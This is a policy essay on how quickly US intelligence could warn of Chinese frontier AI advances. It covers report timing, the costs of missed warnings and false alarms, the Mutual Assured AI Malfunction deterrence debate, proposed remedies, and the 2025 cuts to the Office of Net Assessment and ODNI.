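Warning time is the interval from the first sign of an event to the event itself, minus the time it takes to collect the information, analyse it and deliver the result. Moonshot's founder named Kimi K3 as his company's next model in a report published 197 days before the model's release. Suppose an agency took two weeks to collect that report, six to analyse it and four to clear the analysis and get it to an official. Those 84 days would have left 113 days of warning. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model only 61 days before releasing R1, so with the same delays the agency's warning would have arrived about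 three weeks after the release.

A report published on a fixed schedule adds another delay, because a new sign has to wait for the next edition. The table shows this delay, assuming that signs can appear at any time of year and that each edition takes one month to produce after its information cutoff.

| Schedule | Sign appears six months before the event | Sign appears three months before the event |
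|---|---|---|
| Annual | In time in 42% of cases, with 2.5 months left on average | In time in 17% of cases, with 1 month left |
| Quarterly | Always in time, with 3.5 months left | In time in 67% of cases, with 1 month left |
| Monthly | Always in time, with 4.5 months left | Always in time, with 1.5 months left |

The averages cover only the cases in which the report arrives before the event. With six months' notice, an annual report would arrive too late more often than not, even if its analysts noticed every sign and understood it at once.

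When US agencies published their latest annual threat assessment, in March 2026, estimates of China's lag ranged from three to seven months. By early autumn, any statement in the assessment about the best Chinese model would have been about six months old, a delay comparable to the lag itself. This delay matters more to Congress and the public than to officials, who also receive daily briefings and special reports.

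An annual report is better suited to things that change slowly. Huawei's site at Horinger took 20 months to go from cleared land to a working AI building, so even a yearly survey would have detected it before it opened. There may also be more time to warn of military use, since The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces need years to turn a new model into a battlefield advantage. But a former defence official quoted there thinks that once a model is good enough, what matters is how quickly a military deploys it and connects it to its command systems.

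### What each error costs

When intelligence agencies miss a foreign advance in AI, governments and companies have less time to prepare. If a foreign laboratory has a model that can find flaws in power station software, the stations' operators need time to test and install fixes before somebody exploits those flaws. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that waiting for clear evidence is inadequate for many AI risks because effective countermeasures take time to develop. A late warning does less harm if a government already has countermeasures ready.

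Overestimating a rival's progress can start or speed up a race. American and British scientists pressed for an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far from producing a weapon. The Manhattan Project continued, and one of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left because the original reason for the project no longer applied. Later, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, known as the missile gap, became an argument for building more American missiles, although the Soviet Union had no such lead.

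Officials who wrongly believed that a Chinese company was about to overtake American ones might press American developers to shorten their safety tests. Chinese officials could take the faster American releases as proof of a race and press their own developers to do the same. Exaggerated fears can also lead to badly aimed policy, such as restrictions that hurt ordinary trade without slowing the project that caused the alarm. An agency could now either overestimate or underestimate Chinese progress. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that because China has models that outsiders cannot use, the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

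How much evidence an official needs depends on the response being considered. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is higher than C/B, where C is the precaution's cost and B is the loss it would prevent if the danger is real. After one sighting in the invented example, any precaution that costs less than 13.6 percent of the loss it would prevent is worth taking. Fixing known flaws in important software would easily qualify. Abandoning safety tests probably would not, and neither would attacking the foreign project, which could start a war.

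### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) nevertheless proposes that governments prepare for such attacks. It argues that a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that this threat could deter the attempt. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

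A nuclear power can retaliate after an attack that nobody could overlook, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a government has to act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore recognise a dangerous project while the work is still going on. The proposal relies on espionage for this at first, and on transparency and inspections later.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments will focus too much on chips and data centres, and may miss a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was racing ahead, and attack what was really a national cloud service. It might also miss a powerful new model design.

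Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to confirm it, and that work spread over many laboratories would be difficult to follow. A country close to success would also have good reason to mislead its rivals about its progress. Spying itself could make matters worse, because a government cannot easily tell whether a foreign agent wants to monitor its progress or steal its methods. Each side might then attack first for fear that the other was about to.

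In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their proposal reduces the danger because governments would discuss limits in advance, begin with milder measures and gradually introduce inspections. One critic, David Abecassis, had argued that AI might improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit, since American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response.

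A government with prepared sabotage plans can do more harm in response to a false alarm than one that has prepared only to protect its own systems, though governments might attack on poor evidence even if nobody had written a doctrine for it. With the invented numbers above, a state that attacked after one sighting would be wrong about six times in seven. If it waited for three sightings, it would still be wrong about four times in ten and would miss nearly four-fifths of the hidden projects. Nobody has published real error rates, which could be much better or worse. Starting with milder measures would limit the damage from a mistake, though the rival might not see them as mild.

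The clearest limit that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is on AI research carried out entirely by AI. This research would take place inside a company, on models the public had never used, where foreigners find it hardest to see. Inspectors might detect it, but only if both countries let them in. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on lax security at most laboratories to make detection possible. Arnold agrees that American laboratories are poorly protected, but thinks Chinese ones are much harder to penetrate. If Arnold is right, the United States would be more likely than China to overestimate or underestimate its rival.

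Two alternatives from RAND researchers depend less on detection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. A country that can withstand a rival's lead for a time has less reason to attack on suspicion and loses less if it misses something. Both approaches still require warning, and resilience might not be enough if one country could gain lasting dominance within weeks.

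### Which error each remedy reduces

A remedy can widen coverage, make a real project more likely to show up, reduce the number of false alarms or shorten delays, but few remedies do all four.

Collecting more intelligence mainly reduces misses. Going from 60 percent coverage to full coverage would raise the number of hidden models caught from 18 to 30 out of 50. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more collection but does not order it. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" among the "recommended policy actions". The item covers projects that may affect national security and names the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office as partners. It sets no deadline and, unlike many other items in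 the plan, names no lead agency.

The public record does not show how far the agencies have carried out this recommendation. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a January 2026 hearing, repeats it. The paper reports follow-up on several other recommendations, such as up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, but none on this one. This omission is weak evidence of inaction, because the committee does not oversee the intelligence agencies and their work would be secret.

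There are signs of activity elsewhere. CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models. A Vietnamese news report, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như “vũ khí hạt nhân”*, describes a speech of 30 June 2026 in which the CIA's director said that tracking emerging technology had been his top priority since he took office. He took office about six months before the plan appeared, so the plan may have had little influence on the CIA's efforts.

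President Trump has since created a task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It does not list collecting intelligence on foreign projects, though the White House has released few details. The group has 120 days to report, so its findings are due in early 2027.

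A technical team mainly reduces false alarms, because specialists can tell an ordinary result from a remarkable one. If they cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 20 to 10 percent, one sighting would raise the chance of a hidden model to 24 percent instead of 13.6. They can also prevent some misses by recognising an important paper that others would ignore. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to be the government's centre of technical expertise and its lead agency on AI risks, with enough funding for both roles. They call the Action Plan a high-level blueprint that does not specify who has the authority to do what.

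This remedy has gone further than the others. In June 2025 the commerce secretary assigned CAISI to lead evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. It has done so, but its tests cannot reveal a model that the developer has not let anyone use.

SCSP proposed a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center in 2022. It would map rivals' supply chains, companies and important technologies, forecast economic developments and warn American firms about threats such as theft of their designs. Its analysts could also compare American and foreign industries. For frontier AI, the centre would mainly reduce misses by covering suppliers and smaller companies that a military analyst might ignore. It might also correct overestimates based on ambitions rather than chips and money. The government does not appear to have created a centre under that name, although the CIA had set up its own mission centre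 for technology in 2021.

Red teams address the failure of imagination that Jervis described. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving scientists and engineers a rival's constraints and asking them to build what the rival might build. An American team restricted to the chips that China could buy in 2024 might have found some of DeepSeek's methods for itself. The exercise fails if the participants know too little about the rival and act as they themselves would. It also shows only what is possible, so officials who treat every result as a forecast will have more false alarms.

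Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose giving policymakers a permanent devil's advocate to argue against the accepted view and make them plan for unlikely events. Israel's military intelligence has had such a unit for decades, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 came as a surprise. Colleagues can easily discount someone whose job is to disagree. A devil's advocate is still useful if officials write a contingency plan, even if they never believe the warning.

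Dated, numerical forecasts could reduce both errors, though slowly. The example above used invented rates because nobody has recorded how often a given indicator appears before a Chinese breakthrough and how often it appears without one. An agency that wrote down its forecasts and the evidence for them could begin to estimate those rates after a few years. But forecasting cannot fill a coverage gap, and models that never become public would bias any score of the forecasts' accuracy. No public record shows that US agencies regularly score forecasts about Chinese AI.

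### What the 2025 cuts removed

While the Action Plan asked for more intelligence on foreign AI, the government was cutting offices that studied long-term threats. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and foreign military strength over the long term. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025), his memo reassigned all the staff and cancelled related contracts. CNAS (2025) reports that the office had about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead.

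When the Pentagon closed the Office of Net Assessment, it said it would rebuild the office around its own priorities (Bertuca, 2025, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*). The encyclopaedia article *Office of Net Assessment* cites an October 2025 *Washington Post* report that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it.

For about seven months, then, the Pentagon lacked a small group whose work could have reduced both errors. Comparing two sides can reveal an unexpected foreign strength or show that a frightening foreign programme is behind one's own. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argued that the closure would increase the risk of miscalculation between the United States and China. Four months after closing the office, the administration asked in its Action Plan for regular "AI net assessments"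 of how widely American and rival security services had adopted AI.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced cuts to her own office, ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the cuts would leave about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 that February. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a public report on global trends every four years, and the External Research Council. The functions of centres for cyber threats and for weapons proliferation and biosecurity would move to other parts of ODNI (Defense One, 2025), though the staff cuts may have reduced how much of that work gets done.

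ODNI said that political appointees had brought their own biases into the council's work, and that a draft of the 2025 trends report broke professional standards and served a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave *The New York Times* a different reason: the report's treatment of climate change was inconvenient for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the draft.

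A report that appeared every four years could never have warned of R1 or Kimi K3. By the arithmetic above, even an annual report would often have been too late. The Strategic Futures Group was better placed to study slower surprises, such as new uses of a familiar technology or effects that build up over decades. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider these the greater danger. No other US office is publicly known to have taken over the group's regular long-range report.
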